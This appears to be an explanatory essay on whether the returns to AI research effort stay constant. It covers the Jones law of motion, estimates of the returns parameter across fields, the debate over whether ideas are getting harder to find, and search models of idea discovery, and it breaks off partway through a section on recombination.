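# Paradigm Shifts and Whether Returns to AI Research Effort Stay Constant

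## What the returns parameter measures

Software progress in artificial intelligence is the improvement that comes from better methods rather than more or faster chips. Researchers usually measure it by fixing a level of performance, such as a score on an image-recognition test, and tracking how the computing power needed to reach it changes over time. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) collects several of these measurements. OpenAI found that the computing power needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or by half every 16 months. For large language models, the research institute Epoch AI estimated a halving about every 8 months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The gains came from new network designs, better training algorithms, cleaner data and many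 small tweaks.

Algorithmic efficiency (A) is the inverse of the computing power a system needs for a given level of performance, so A doubles when the same performance takes half the computing power. This measure leaves out abilities that no earlier system had with any amount of computing power, which Eth and Davidson think matter more than getting old abilities with less of it. They count such an improvement as a doubling when it adds as much to an AI system's useful output as doubling efficiency would, but nobody has a direct measure of that.

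Laboratories raised efficiency by putting more people and more experiments into research every year. To predict what happens when that input changes, a forecaster needs an exchange rate between effort and efficiency. This matters most if AI systems come to do the research themselves, because the input could then grow very fast. Most forecasting models take the exchange rate from past data and hold it constant. For example, *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how automation would spread through the economy, has a default value of 1.25, based on past progress in fields such as computer vision and computer chess.

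### The Jones law of motion

The equation behind these numbers comes from the economist Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995 to describe productivity growth in a whole economy. Economists have since applied it to computer hardware, crop yields and medicine. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use it for software in this form:

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ A^(−β) I^λ

The left-hand side is the proportional growth rate of efficiency. On the right, I is research effort, which may be the number of researchers, the number of experiments or an index of both. The constant θ sets the overall pace, and its value depends on the units of A and I.

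The parallel-effort exponent λ determines how much extra research effort speeds up progress at a given moment. With λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. With λ = 0.5, they make progress only about 41% faster, because they duplicate one another's work or get in one another's way.

The fishing-out exponent β measures how much harder proportional progress becomes as efficiency rises. If β is 0, past progress doesn't affect the growth rate that a given research effort can sustain. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves that rate. Economists have evidence from many fields that β is above 0, meaning that ideas get harder to find.

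The returns parameter is the ratio r = λ/β. Its meaning is easiest to see after integrating the law between two dates:

A(t₂)^β − A(t₁)^β = βθ ∫ I^λ dt

If λ = 1, the integral is the total number of researcher-years spent. Once efficiency has risen far above its starting level, doubling that total doubles A^β, so A doubles 1/β times, and 1/β is r. This matches Eth and Davidson's definition of r as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. For other values of λ, the same relationship holds if effort grows at a steady rate, because cumulative effort then grows at the same rate as effort. The constant θ does not affect r, so two fields can have the same r even if one progresses ten times faster than the other.

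### Estimating r from two growth rates

Few fields have data good enough to fit the whole law, so most published figures rest on a shortcut. Write g_A for the growth rate of efficiency and g_I for that of effort. Taking logarithms of the law and differentiating with respect to time gives

(dg_A/dt)/g_A = λ g_I − β g_A

If efficiency grows at a steady rate, the left-hand side is zero, so λ g_I = β g_A and r = λ/β = g_A/g_I.

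The ratio estimate of r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, with both rates logarithmic. If effort in a field grows 50% a year and efficiency doubles every year, the rates are ln 1.5 = 0.405 and ln 2 = 0.693, so r is 0.693/0.405, or about 1.71. Dividing the percentages, 100 by 50, would wrongly give 2. As a check, effort takes 1.71 years to double, and efficiency doubles 1.71 times in that period.

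*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates the parameter for frontier AI in the same way. It pools four measures of algorithmic progress into a rate of 0.92 a year and divides that by the growth rate of staff at the leading laboratories, 0.86 a year, which is a little under a 2.4-fold annual rise. The result is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Much of the interval's width comes from the rate of algorithmic progress, on which sources differ by a factor of ten. The two rates also cover different periods. The staff figures mostly run from late 2022, while the main efficiency measure covers April 2024 to November 2025. This mismatch would not affect the result if both rates were steady, but they may not have been.

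The shortcut also cannot recover λ and β separately. An r of 1.71 fits λ = 1 with β = 0.58 as well as it fits λ = 0.5 with β = 0.29. The difference is harmless while effort keeps growing smoothly, but if effort suddenly rose tenfold, progress would speed up tenfold in the first case and only about threefold in the second. More data does not always help separate the two. In the American productivity statistics that Erdil and colleagues examined, effort and output rose so closely together that 67 annual observations gave about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent ones would.

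The steady-growth condition is the larger worry, and computer chess shows how much it can matter. Stockfish is an open-source chess engine whose developers log every test, which gives a detailed history of both effort and efficiency. Effort grew 23% a year and efficiency 55%, so dividing the growth rates gives an estimate of 2.4 for r. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the full law to 255 observations, they got λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48, hence r = 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. With those exponents, effort growing at 23% a year supports efficiency growth of only about 19% a year in the long run. Stockfish was temporarily improving much faster than that, so the ratio estimate, which assumes steady growth, was too high.

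The same researchers compared the shortcut with fitted values in four other kinds of software. These included SAT solvers, which look for a way to satisfy a set of logical conditions, and linear programming, which finds the best plan under linear constraints.

| Field | Ratio estimate | Fitted r | Efficiency data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.45 | 1.44 (0.82 to 2.42) | one average rate, 2012–2022 |
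| Reinforcement learning, data needed | 1.66 | 1.58 (0.46 to 3.67) | one average rate, 2015–2019 |
| SAT solvers | 4.17 | 3.54 (1.28 to 6.90) | one average rate, 1997–2018 |
| Linear programming | 1.51 | 1.08 (0.25 to 3.10) | one average rate, 1998–2018 |
| Stockfish | 2.4 | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) | 255 observations |

The ranges in brackets run from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The close match for computer vision probably shouldn't reassure us, because the top four fits will tend to land near the ratio. Each started from broad prior assumptions and updated them on a single number, and Erdil and colleagues had scaled those assumptions so that steady joint growth was the typical case. Chess is the only field in the table with enough data to test the shortcut properly, and there the shortcut was off by a factor of three.

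### Why the value 1 matters

Suppose AI systems do all the research and the stock of computing power stays fixed at c. Research effort is then the number of AI researchers that the chips can run, which is proportional to how efficiently they run: I = cA. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* sets out the case in these terms. Putting cA into the law gives

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ c^λ A^(λ−β)

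The exponent λ − β equals β(r − 1), the form that *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) uses. When r is above 1, the exponent is positive and every gain in efficiency raises the growth rate, so progress speeds up even with human labour and computing power held fixed. This is called self-sustaining acceleration. When r is below 1, every gain lowers the growth rate, and when r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. For illustration, the paper takes λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes the exponent 0.39, so each doubling of efficiency would raise the growth rate by about 31%.

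Eth and Davidson illustrate the mechanism with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes eighteen, four researchers need four and a half months, and progress keeps slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half. If the requirement then keeps growing by half each time, infinitely many doublings fit into eight months from the start. Each doubling takes more papers than the last in both versions. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on whether the number of papers required grows more slowly or more quickly than the workforce, which doubles each time.

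Physical limits would stop any real process well before infinity, and behavior changes less sharply at the threshold in practice than in the algebra. If r were 0.7 and the first doubling took a month, each later doubling would take 35% longer than the one before, but efficiency would still rise about 30-fold in a little under a year. With r = 3, each doubling would take 63% as long as the one before.

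One condition for r = 1 to be the right dividing line is that A measures the efficiency of *running* AI systems, since that determines how many researchers the chips can support. Epoch AI points out that neither set of figures exactly matches this definition, because the computer-vision figures concern training and the reinforcement-learning figures concern how much data a system needs.

The r > 1 condition also assumes that research requires only thinking, but AI researchers need chips for experiments too. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out how this changes the condition. If abundant AI labour substitutes easily for experiments, the condition stays at r > 1. In an intermediate case, where experiments account for a fixed share γ of research input, it becomes r > 1/(1 − γ), so a half share for experiments raises the threshold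 to 2. If labour substitutes poorly for experiments, even an unlimited supply of AI researchers adds a limited amount, and acceleration requires β below 0, meaning that ideas would have to get easier to find as the field advanced. Whitfill and Wu remark that a constant number of human researchers could also set off an explosion in that case.

Despite these qualifications, r remains central to the debate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, uses the same law and r > 1 condition, and finds the evidence on software inconclusive. In Tadepalli's comparison, published central estimates range from about 0.8 to 4. Several are close enough to 1 that a modest error would change a forecast from acceleration to slowdown.

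### One number across changes of method

Applying a past estimate of r to future years assumes that θ, β and λ stay fixed. But methods changed during the years that the estimates cover. The language-model data from 2012 to 2023 include the arrival of the transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and nearly all large language models now use. Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers began to evaluate positions with a small neural network.

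A paradigm here is a shared basic method within which researchers make successive improvements, such as hand-built image features or the transformer. A regime is a period over which the parameters of the law of motion can be treated as fixed. A new paradigm need not start a new regime, since improvements might be as hard to find as before. The parameters might also drift within a single paradigm. How the new method enters the equation determines whether a new paradigm changes the parameters, and whether it does so for a few years or permanently.

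The data make this hard to settle. The law has three unknown parameters, so fitting it to even one regime takes at least four dated measurements of efficiency, and more if the data are noisy. For four of its five fields, the table gives only a single average growth rate, which is not enough to detect a change in r. The ratio estimate can't detect one either, because it is valid only where growth was steady.

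Suppose effort grew at a constant rate for ten years while r was 1.6 for the first five and 0.8 for the rest. If we ignore the transition between the two periods, the ratio estimate for the decade is 1.2. A forecaster who applied that figure to automated research would predict acceleration, even though the returns in the most recent years imply a slowdown. If a new method then brought r back to 1.6, a forecaster who had used only the recent years would have wrongly predicted a slowdown.

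## Why earlier ideas help or hinder later ones

The exponent β measures the net result of two effects that past discoveries have on later research. Economists call the helpful effect standing on shoulders, after Newton's remark about seeing further from the shoulders of giants. For example, a good software library for training neural networks makes every later experiment easier to run. The harmful effect is fishing out, in which researchers try the easy and obvious ideas first and leave the harder ones for later.

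Both effects can reach a whole field at once because using an idea doesn't use it up. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, a magazine article on the economics of growth, gives the example of a car maker that opens a second factory. The company has to buy new machines and hire new workers, but it can reuse its designs and the assembly-line method for free.

### Two effects in one exponent

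Multiplying both sides of the Jones law by A gives the absolute gain in efficiency per unit of time:

dA/dt = θ A^φ I^λ, where φ = 1 − β

When A is 1% higher, the same research effort produces φ% more. Suppose better tools raise that output by s% and the loss of easy ideas lowers it by f%. Then φ = s − f, and economists can infer only this difference from growth data. A φ of 0 could mean that past ideas have little effect on research, or that they have large helpful and harmful effects that cancel out. The law also doesn't explain why φ has the value it has, though some economists derive it from how researchers search among ideas and combine them.

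In the economist Paul Romer's 1990 model, φ and λ are both 1. The growth rate is then θI, so a research team of fixed size keeps efficiency growing exponentially forever, and doubling the team permanently doubles the growth rate. Since β is 0, r is infinite. These results require φ to be exactly 1. With a fixed team, A would reach infinity in a finite time if φ were slightly higher, and its growth rate would fall toward zero if φ were slightly lower.

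Jones objected in 1995 that research effort had grown many times over without a matching rise in economic growth, and he allowed φ to be below 1. A fixed team's proportional progress then slows over time, and steady growth requires a steadily growing team. In this notation, r is λ/(1 − φ). If φ is below 0, the same team adds less to A each year than the year before.

To see the difference, take a fixed team that starts at A = 1 with a growth rate of 10% a year, and look at it again after fifty years:

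| φ | β | A after 50 years | Yearly gain in A (0.10 at the start) | Growth rate (10% at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Romer) | 0 | 148 | 14.8 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 12.3 | 0.35 | 2.9% |
| 0 | 1 | 6.0 | 0.10 | 1.7% |
| −1 | 2 | 3.3 | 0.03 | 0.9% |

People tend to misunderstand one another about cases like the row with φ = 0.5. The team adds three and a half times as much to A each year as it did at the start, so earlier ideas do help later ones. But the growth rate of A has fallen by more than two thirds, so ideas have also become harder to find in the sense that matters for β. Someone who hears that φ is positive may conclude that research is getting easier, and may then be surprised that β is positive too. Both are positive for every φ between 0 and 1.

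Values in this range are common in economic models. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) sets φ at 1/2 and the exponent on research labour at 2/5, in line with its survey of earlier estimates. If labour were the only input, these values would give an r of 0.8.

### Chips, crops, medicine and the whole economy

The best-known evidence that β is above 0 comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They split growth into two factors, the effective number of researchers and research productivity, which is growth per effective researcher. They mostly calculated the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by researchers' wages. In the Jones law with λ = 1, research productivity equals θA^(−β), so a steady decline means β is above 0.

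The main example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. From 1971 to 2014, chip density grew at a steady 35% a year, while the effective number of researchers working on it rose 18-fold. Each doubling therefore took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971, and research productivity fell by about 7% a year.

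Density grew about five times as fast as research effort, so even with the 18-fold rise in effort, the ratio estimate of r is about 5, well above the values near 1 that people argue over for AI software. Research can get much harder and still have a high r, because r also depends on how much progress the extra effort produces.

Returns were much lower for crops. Between 1969 and 2009, yields of the main American crops grew by about 1.5% a year, while research effort on them grew between sixfold and 24-fold, depending on the crop. That implies an r of only about 0.2 to 0.3.

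For medicine, Bloom and colleagues measured output by the years of life saved by falling death rates, and effort by the number of scientific articles or clinical trials. They found that research productivity on various cancers and heart disease fell by factors of 1.2 to 25.3. An OECD review also cites Jack Scannell's finding that the number of new drug molecules discovered per dollar has fallen dramatically.

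Bloom and colleagues measured progress in the American economy as a whole by growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that additional labour and capital don't explain. Research effort rose about 20-fold from the 1930s while productivity growth slowed, so research productivity fell by a factor of about 41. They calculated that research effort must double every 13 years to keep the economy growing at the same rate. If λ is 1, their central estimate of β is 3.1 and φ is about −2.1, so fishing out outweighs standing on shoulders even in absolute terms.

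All of these calculations attribute the whole decline to harder ideas, but some of it could come from duplication. If λ were 0.5, an 18-fold rise in effort would by itself lower output per researcher about fourfold, and harder ideas would account for only the remaining fourfold or so. The ratio estimate of r would stay at about 5.

### Can new product lines make up for old ones?

After Jones's objection, several economists defended the idea of constant research productivity by arguing that a growing economy keeps adding products, which spreads its researchers over more and more product lines. Research productivity could then stay constant within each line while the aggregate figures seemed to show a decline. Bloom and colleagues tested this on narrow cases such as chips and corn, and found steep declines in research productivity within those lines.

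Alternatively, every line of research may become less productive while people keep opening new ones, in which case we could learn nothing about research as a whole from the narrow cases. Bloom and colleagues considered the extreme case, in which nobody can improve an existing product and all growth comes from inventing new ones. The right measure is then research productivity for the whole economy, which had also fallen. New lines may have slowed the decline, but on this evidence they did not stop it.

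The general conclusion therefore depends on the economy-wide data. Bloom made much the same point in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, saying it is fairly obvious that individual areas slow down and that the question is whether enough new fields appear to offset this. Unfortunately, the economy-wide data are also the weakest part of the evidence.

### What counts as an idea

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, object first to how Bloom et al. define an idea. By 2014 chip makers were adding transistors about 1.16 million times faster than in 1971, with 18 times as many researchers. If an idea adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold. If it adds a fixed percentage, research productivity fell 18-fold. The critics conclude that the result depends on which definition is used. Equitable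 Growth's *Should-Read*, a short commentary on an earlier draft, also questioned why proportional growth should be the benchmark.

The two figures are consistent because, with λ = 1, both follow from the same equation with φ at about 0.79 and β at about 0.21. The first figure is A^φ and the second is A^β. The objection applies to a casual reading of the title but doesn't change the estimate of r. Bloom and colleagues partly concede the objection by suggesting that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" might be a more accurate title.

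A more serious complaint is that the unit changes between cases. Life expectancy seemed to rise along a straight line, so Bloom and colleagues counted years of life gained rather than percentage growth. Guzey and colleagues point out that matching the unit to the historical trend keeps measured idea output roughly constant, so any rise in the number of researchers must appear as a fall in their productivity. They also note that crop yields rose along a straight line, yet the crop study used percentage growth. For medicine, using percentage growth would give a 1.9-fold decline in research productivity, while a logarithmic unit would give a 1.2-fold increase.

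The value of r depends on the scale used for A. Measuring progress by A² instead of A would double r for the same history. Erdil and colleagues suggest choosing the scale on which exponentially growing effort should eventually produce exponential progress, though it isn't always obvious which scale that is. Algorithmic efficiency has a more natural scale than life expectancy because halving the computing power needed for a task is the same proportional saving from any starting point. Scores on tests of a model's abilities have no such natural scale.

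### Who counts as a researcher

Guzey and colleagues tried to see how far they could push down the 18-fold figure for chips. Removing research unrelated to semiconductors takes it to 8, an adjustment Bloom and colleagues had already made. Guzey and colleagues then assumed that half of the remaining semiconductor work was unrelated to transistor density, which gives 4. Next they assumed that the most gifted people had left for software and other fashionable fields, cutting ideas per researcher to a quarter, which gives 1. Finally they supposed that older and more bureaucratic firms had made the work twice as hard, which turns the 18-fold increase into a decrease by half.

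Only the first of these steps rests on data about the firms' research, and the critics say they don't believe the endpoint. Their exercise still shows how sensitive r is to the estimate of research effort. Density doubled about 20 times, so an 18-fold rise in effort, which is a little over four doublings, gives an r of about 5. An 8-fold rise (three doublings) gives nearly 7, and a 4-fold rise (two doublings) gives 10. If effort didn't rise at all, the ratio estimate would be infinite and the data would look like Romer's case.

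Dividing spending by wages corrects for researchers becoming more expensive. But Erdil and colleagues, citing 2023 work by the economists Ekerdt and Wu, note that it may not correct for the marginal researcher being less productive than the average one. If a field expands by drawing in people less suited to it, its head count grows faster than its real research effort, and the ratio estimate of r is too low. Estimates for AI that use staff numbers at the leading laboratories have the same weakness.

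The estimate of r also depends on where one draws the boundary of the field. For a chess engine, one could count the people working on the leading engines or everybody who works on game-playing programs. A new field's narrow count starts near zero and can grow much faster than a broad one, which gives a lower r for the same progress. A count of people also leaves out contributions such as discoveries in neighbouring fields and the computing power available for experiments.

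### Harder ideas or harder growth

Bloom and colleagues infer the output of new ideas from growth, so anything that stops a good idea from raising output looks like a shortage of ideas. For example, if breeders keep producing better seeds but farmers don't buy them, yields stagnate and the breeders seem to have become unproductive.

In *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025), Teresa Fort and colleagues tried to measure ideas more directly by linking American census records of firms to the firms' patents. The average firm produced 50% more patents per research dollar than in 1977. The ratio varies enough that the increase may not be real, but there is no sign of the steep fall that Bloom and colleagues would lead one to expect. Firms also produced about three times as many breakthrough patents per dollar as in 1977, meaning patents whose wording differs from that of earlier patents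 but resembles that of later ones. Yet the stock market valued the average patent less than before. An article in Asterisk attributes this to markets in which better firms no longer take customers from worse ones.

The evidence on patents is less decisive than it looks because patent counts don't show how much each patent raises productivity. Suppose research effort produces patents at a constant rate. If each patent raises productivity by a fixed percentage, φ is 1 and research isn't getting harder. If each adds a fixed amount, φ is 0 and β is 1, so proportional growth per researcher falls as productivity rises. The breakthrough measure helps with the worry that patents have become trivial, but it tracks how much later patents resemble a given patent, not how much the invention raised output. Changes in patent law can also alter the number of patents without any change in research.

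The debate over markets matters less for algorithmic efficiency, because researchers can measure how much computing power a new training method saves without waiting for customers to adopt it.

Total factor productivity is also a flawed measure. Guzey and colleagues observe that in the United States it fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose 16%, and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. The measure also leaves out most of the value of free products such as Wikipedia. These gaps make research look less productive than it is. But total factor productivity also rises when labour and capital move to better uses, which can have the opposite effect, and removing that part would lower the estimated r. Bloom and colleagues had considered both reallocation and the omission of foreign research, and maintained that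 reasonable corrections wouldn't change their basic point.

### Refitting the American data

Erdil and colleagues accepted Bloom and colleagues' data for the sake of argument and asked how well it supports the Jones law. From 1948 to 2014, productivity grew by an average of 1.41% a year and research input by 5.15%, so the ratio estimate is 0.27, close to the 0.32 that Bloom and colleagues report. They fitted a version of the law with random shocks, because productivity fell in some years and a plain regression can't handle that.

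The best fit had β = 5.42 and λ = 1.33, which gives an r of about 0.25. The standard errors were about 2.5 on β and 0.8 on λ. Erdil and colleagues repeated the fit on 100 resampled versions of the data, and in six of them λ was negative, which would mean that more research slows progress. A test of whether λ differs from 0 gave a p-value of 0.13, above the usual threshold of 0.05. So the data do not show with any confidence that research effort, as Bloom and colleagues measured it, affected American productivity at all.

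This result is strange, but nobody involved thinks that research is useless. The problem, again, is that effort and productivity rose almost in step. When Erdil and colleagues kept only the resampled fits with λ above 0, r was 0.251 with a standard error of 0.056. That estimate is precise if one already believes that this measure of effort drives this measure of productivity, but that belief has to come from other evidence. Erdil and colleagues think that this strengthens Guzey and colleagues' complaint about the choice of inputs.

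### What one exponent cannot show

The Jones law has another limit that better data on effort would not remove. Under the law, the difficulty of the next improvement depends only on the current value of A, regardless of whether the field got there by refining one method for decades or by abandoning several exhausted methods for new ones.

A single exponent fitted to a field's whole record can hide how much progress depends on new methods. In a made-up field with numbers close to those for chips, λ is 1 and each doubling of efficiency within any one method halves research productivity, so β and r are both 1. After every five doublings, a new method raises research productivity 16-fold, undoing four of the five halvings. Over 20 doublings, the net decline is 16-fold, and fitting a single exponent to the whole record gives a β of 0.2 and an r of 5. That r is a fair forecast only if new methods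 keep arriving at the same rate. If they stop, r falls to 1, a change that could not be predicted from the fitted exponent.

The evidence may even understate how often outside discoveries renew a field, because research in such fields is hard to track in a single series. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of artificial light, but the improvements came from electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they gave up because they couldn't construct one series for all the research involved. On chips, Guzey and colleagues make the related point that an economist working a century or two earlier would have had to study mechanical gears, relays or vacuum tubes, and could not have known that the transistor was coming.

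## Search and recombination as sources of constant returns

When λ is 1, the Jones law implies that each doubling of efficiency takes 2^β times as much research as the one before, no matter how advanced the field is. It isn't obvious why this ratio should stay constant, since each doubling could be twice as hard as the last for a while and then ten times as hard. Economists have tried to explain it by modeling how researchers find ideas. Some treat research as a search for the best of many candidate methods, while others treat new ideas as combinations of old ones. Both approaches can produce a constant r, but only if good ideas become rare in a particular way.

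### Keeping the best of many trials

Evenson and Kislev (1976), in *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research*, based their theory on the history of sugarcane breeding. Breeders grow many seedlings, compare them and keep the best. In the model, each seedling is a random draw from a distribution of possible yields. Farmers switch to the best plant in a new batch only if it yields more than the variety in use.

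At a breeding station in Barbados, such a search became less productive over time. From 1880 its breeders selected from randomly crossed plants. They released ten important commercial varieties between 1902 and 1912, one between 1914 and 1928, and one more, with three minor ones, between 1928 and 1939. In 1929 the station also began crossing plants deliberately for particular traits, and by 1939 this second programme had produced 14 important varieties. During that decade the old programme tested about 13,000 seedlings for each success, while the new one tested about 1,800 for each of its first five successes and 2,700 for each of the next nine.

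The new method was therefore about seven times as productive as the old one at first, and about five times a little later. The counts are small and come from one crop on one island. But the breeders counted their failures too, while most studies of research productivity have to infer the number of attempts from spending or staff.

In any search that makes independent draws, improvements become rarer over time, whatever the distribution. After N draws, the chance that the next one beats all the others is about 1/N, since each draw is equally likely to be the best. The returns parameter also depends on how large the improvements are, which varies with the distribution.

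### What N draws yield

Let S(x) be the share of candidate ideas with quality x or higher. If one candidate in a thousand reaches some quality level, a thousand draws should include about one such candidate. So the quality Z of the best of N draws roughly satisfies N × S(Z) = 1. Jones (2022) proves in *Recipes and Economic Growth* that, for any continuous distribution of quality, N × S(Z) remains random as N grows, but its distribution converges to one with a mean of 1.

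Suppose each researcher tries one idea a year, so that cumulative research N is the number of ideas tried, and A is the quality of the best idea so far.

The first case is a Pareto distribution, which has a thick upper tail: S(x) = x^(−α). A then grows as N^(1/α), and differentiating gives

(1/A)(dA/dt) = (1/α)(1/N)(dN/dt) = (1/α) A^(−α) I

This is the Jones law with λ = 1 and β = α, so r stays constant at 1/α. It stays constant because, in a Pareto tail, ideas twice as good are always rarer by the same factor, 2^α.

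With an exponential tail, S(x) = e^(−x), the quality of the best idea grows only as ln N, so each doubling of cumulative research adds the same absolute amount but a shrinking percentage. The local return, meaning the percentage gain in A from 1% more cumulative research, is 1/ln N, or about 0.14 after a thousand draws and 0.07 after a million. Doubling the quality of the best idea requires squaring the number of draws. Going from a thousand draws to a million doubles quality and takes about ten doublings of cumulative research, and doubling quality again takes about twenty more.

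If quality has a ceiling, returns to search fall toward zero as the number of draws grows. For candidates spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of a thousand draws is on average within 0.1% of the maximum, and the local return after N draws is about 1/N.

The table gives the local return for these cases and two others, using approximations that hold for large N.

| Distribution of quality | Best of N draws | Local return at N = 1,000 | Local return at N = 1,000,000 |
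|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, α = 1 | N | 1 | 1 |
| Pareto, α = 2 | √N | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lognormal | e^√(2 ln N) | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Exponential | ln N | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Normal | √(2 ln N) | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 1 − 1/N | 0.001 | 0.000001 |

The lognormal row probably deserves the most attention from forecasters. A lognormal distribution arises when many independent factors multiply together, which is a natural way to model the quality of a complicated method. Its local return falls slowly. For a lognormal of any width, the return after a million draws is about 71% of the return after a thousand. If a field's cumulative effort grows by 50% a year, that decline takes 17 years and would be undetectable in the sort of data behind most estimates of r. Yet it could lower r from 1.2 to 0.85, which is below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

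### Why Kortum chose the Pareto distribution

Kortum (1997), *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, uses the search model to explain why American research employment rose steeply for decades while the number of patents stayed roughly flat and productivity kept growing. In the model, a patent is a draw that beats the best existing technique for making a product. If I is current research effort and N is cumulative research, the chance that a draw sets a record is about 1/N, so the rate of patenting is proportional to I/N, the growth rate of cumulative research. When research effort grows at a steady rate, patents arrive at a constant rate, and patents per researcher fall.

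That explanation works for any distribution, but accounting for constant productivity growth requires an assumption about the distribution. If patents arrive at a constant rate and productivity grows at a constant percentage rate, the average patent must raise productivity by a constant percentage. Kortum's *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994), an earlier version of the paper, proves that only the Pareto distribution has this property at every level of technology. Under that distribution, productivity growth is r times the growth rate of cumulative research.

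Kortum inferred the Pareto shape from steady growth and had no independent evidence for it, so using that shape to argue that growth will stay steady would be circular.

A Pareto distribution of idea quality is less exotic than it sounds, since it means only that the logarithm of quality has an exponential distribution. Suppose one candidate AI training method in ten halves the computing power needed, one in a hundred cuts it to a quarter, and one in a thousand cuts it to an eighth. Each further halving is ten times rarer, so α = log₂ 10 = 3.3 and r is about 0.3. This pattern is enough for constant returns if it holds for proportional rather than absolute savings and continues far beyond the range anyone has explored.

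Large values of r are harder to get, because an r above 1 needs α below 1, and a Pareto distribution with α at or below 1 has an infinite mean. Kortum rules this out by assumption, which keeps r below 1 in his model. With r = 1.25, the default in GATE, α is 0.8. Of every hundred candidate methods better than the current best, about 57 would have to be more than twice as good as it, and the same would have to be true after each later improvement. Most people who have tried to improve a mature system would find this hard to believe. A real distribution could avoid the infinite mean by following the Pareto shape for a long way and then stopping, but searching a fixed set of candidates is still an awkward basis for believing that r is above 1.

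Kortum's own evidence suggests much lower values. He reports that econometric estimates of the corresponding parameter, which measures how much productivity rises with cumulative research, are generally below 0.1. With estimates that low, his model can match the share of national resources spent on research, but industrial research then explains only 10–20% of productivity growth. When he instead chose parameters to match the growth of both research and productivity, the model predicted more spending on research than actually occurs, at least for moderate discount rates.

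### Searching in better places

As a field advances, people learn where to look instead of searching the same candidates. *Innovation as a search process*, a teaching note on Kortum's model, shows that growth fades to zero if the distribution of ideas and the number of researchers are both fixed. But if the worst idea a researcher might try improves in proportion to the best idea in use, the chance of beating the best idea never falls. The result is Romer's case, in which r is infinite.

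Intermediate cases are more plausible. Suppose a 1% improvement in the best idea raises the quality of the worst candidate by s%. The chance of success then falls as A^(−α(1−s)) instead of A^(−α), and

r = 1/(α(1 − s))

With α = 2, r is 0.5 without learning and 1.25 with s = 0.6. This version allows r to exceed 1 without an infinite mean, and its formula includes both the standing-on-shoulders and fishing-out effects. For r to stay constant, the rate of learning now has to stay the same as the field advances, as does the tail of the distribution.

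Kortum's model lets past research improve the distributions from which researchers draw new techniques. *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* argues that this effect is limited, because with a strong enough effect, patents per researcher would not have fallen. That argument depends on the patent record, and Fort and colleagues found no fall in patents per research dollar.

### A new paradigm as a new distribution

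In a search model, a new paradigm is a new set of candidates to try. Evenson and Kislev distinguish applied research, which draws candidates from the existing distribution, from basic research, which changes the distribution. Basic research can raise the average, widen the spread, or discover a new distribution. As an example of widening the spread, they cite the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines, which collected 15,000 rice varieties and so gave breeders much more varied material.

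When the average quality of ideas rises, progress speeds up and then slows again. Suppose researchers draw ideas from an exponential distribution, with quality measured in units of its standard deviation, and have already made a million draws. Their best idea has a quality of about 13.8, and another draw raises that best by about one millionth on average. Somebody then discovers a second population of ideas whose distribution has the same shape but is shifted up by 5. Researchers need about 6,700 draws from it to match the old best, so at first the new method looks worse than the old one. At that point, another draw adds about 1/6,700 on average, so progress is about 150 times as fast as before the discovery. After 100,000 draws from the new population, it is only ten times as fast, and it keeps slowing.

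The Barbados figures look like a mild version of this. Deliberate crossing raised the success rate, and the success rate then began to drop.

The local return falls within each population, so a steady r depends on the arrival of new populations, which applied researchers cannot influence in this model. Evenson and Kislev prove that if basic knowledge advances at a constant rate and applied research stays at a constant level, technology eventually improves at exactly the rate of basic knowledge. More applied research narrows the gap between what is known and what is used, but does not change the long-run rate of progress. For an exponential distribution, doubling the number of trials in each period raises yields once, by about 0.7 standard deviations. A forecaster who compared past yields with past applied research could credit breeders with progress that came from geneticists, and so expect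 too much from hiring more breeders.

They also argue that researchers abandon a population when the expected gain from one more trial no longer covers its cost. Whether a population is exhausted therefore depends on the cost of trials as well as on the ideas, and a fall in that cost can make an abandoned population worth searching again. The same reasoning would apply to software.

### Ideas made from other ideas

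So far we have assumed that the candidates already exist, but most inventions reuse earlier ones. Jones gives the example of Gutenberg's press, which combined movable type, paper, ink and a wine press. Citing work by Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas, he reports that new combinations of existing technologies accounted for half of American patents in the 1800s and more than 75% in recent decades.

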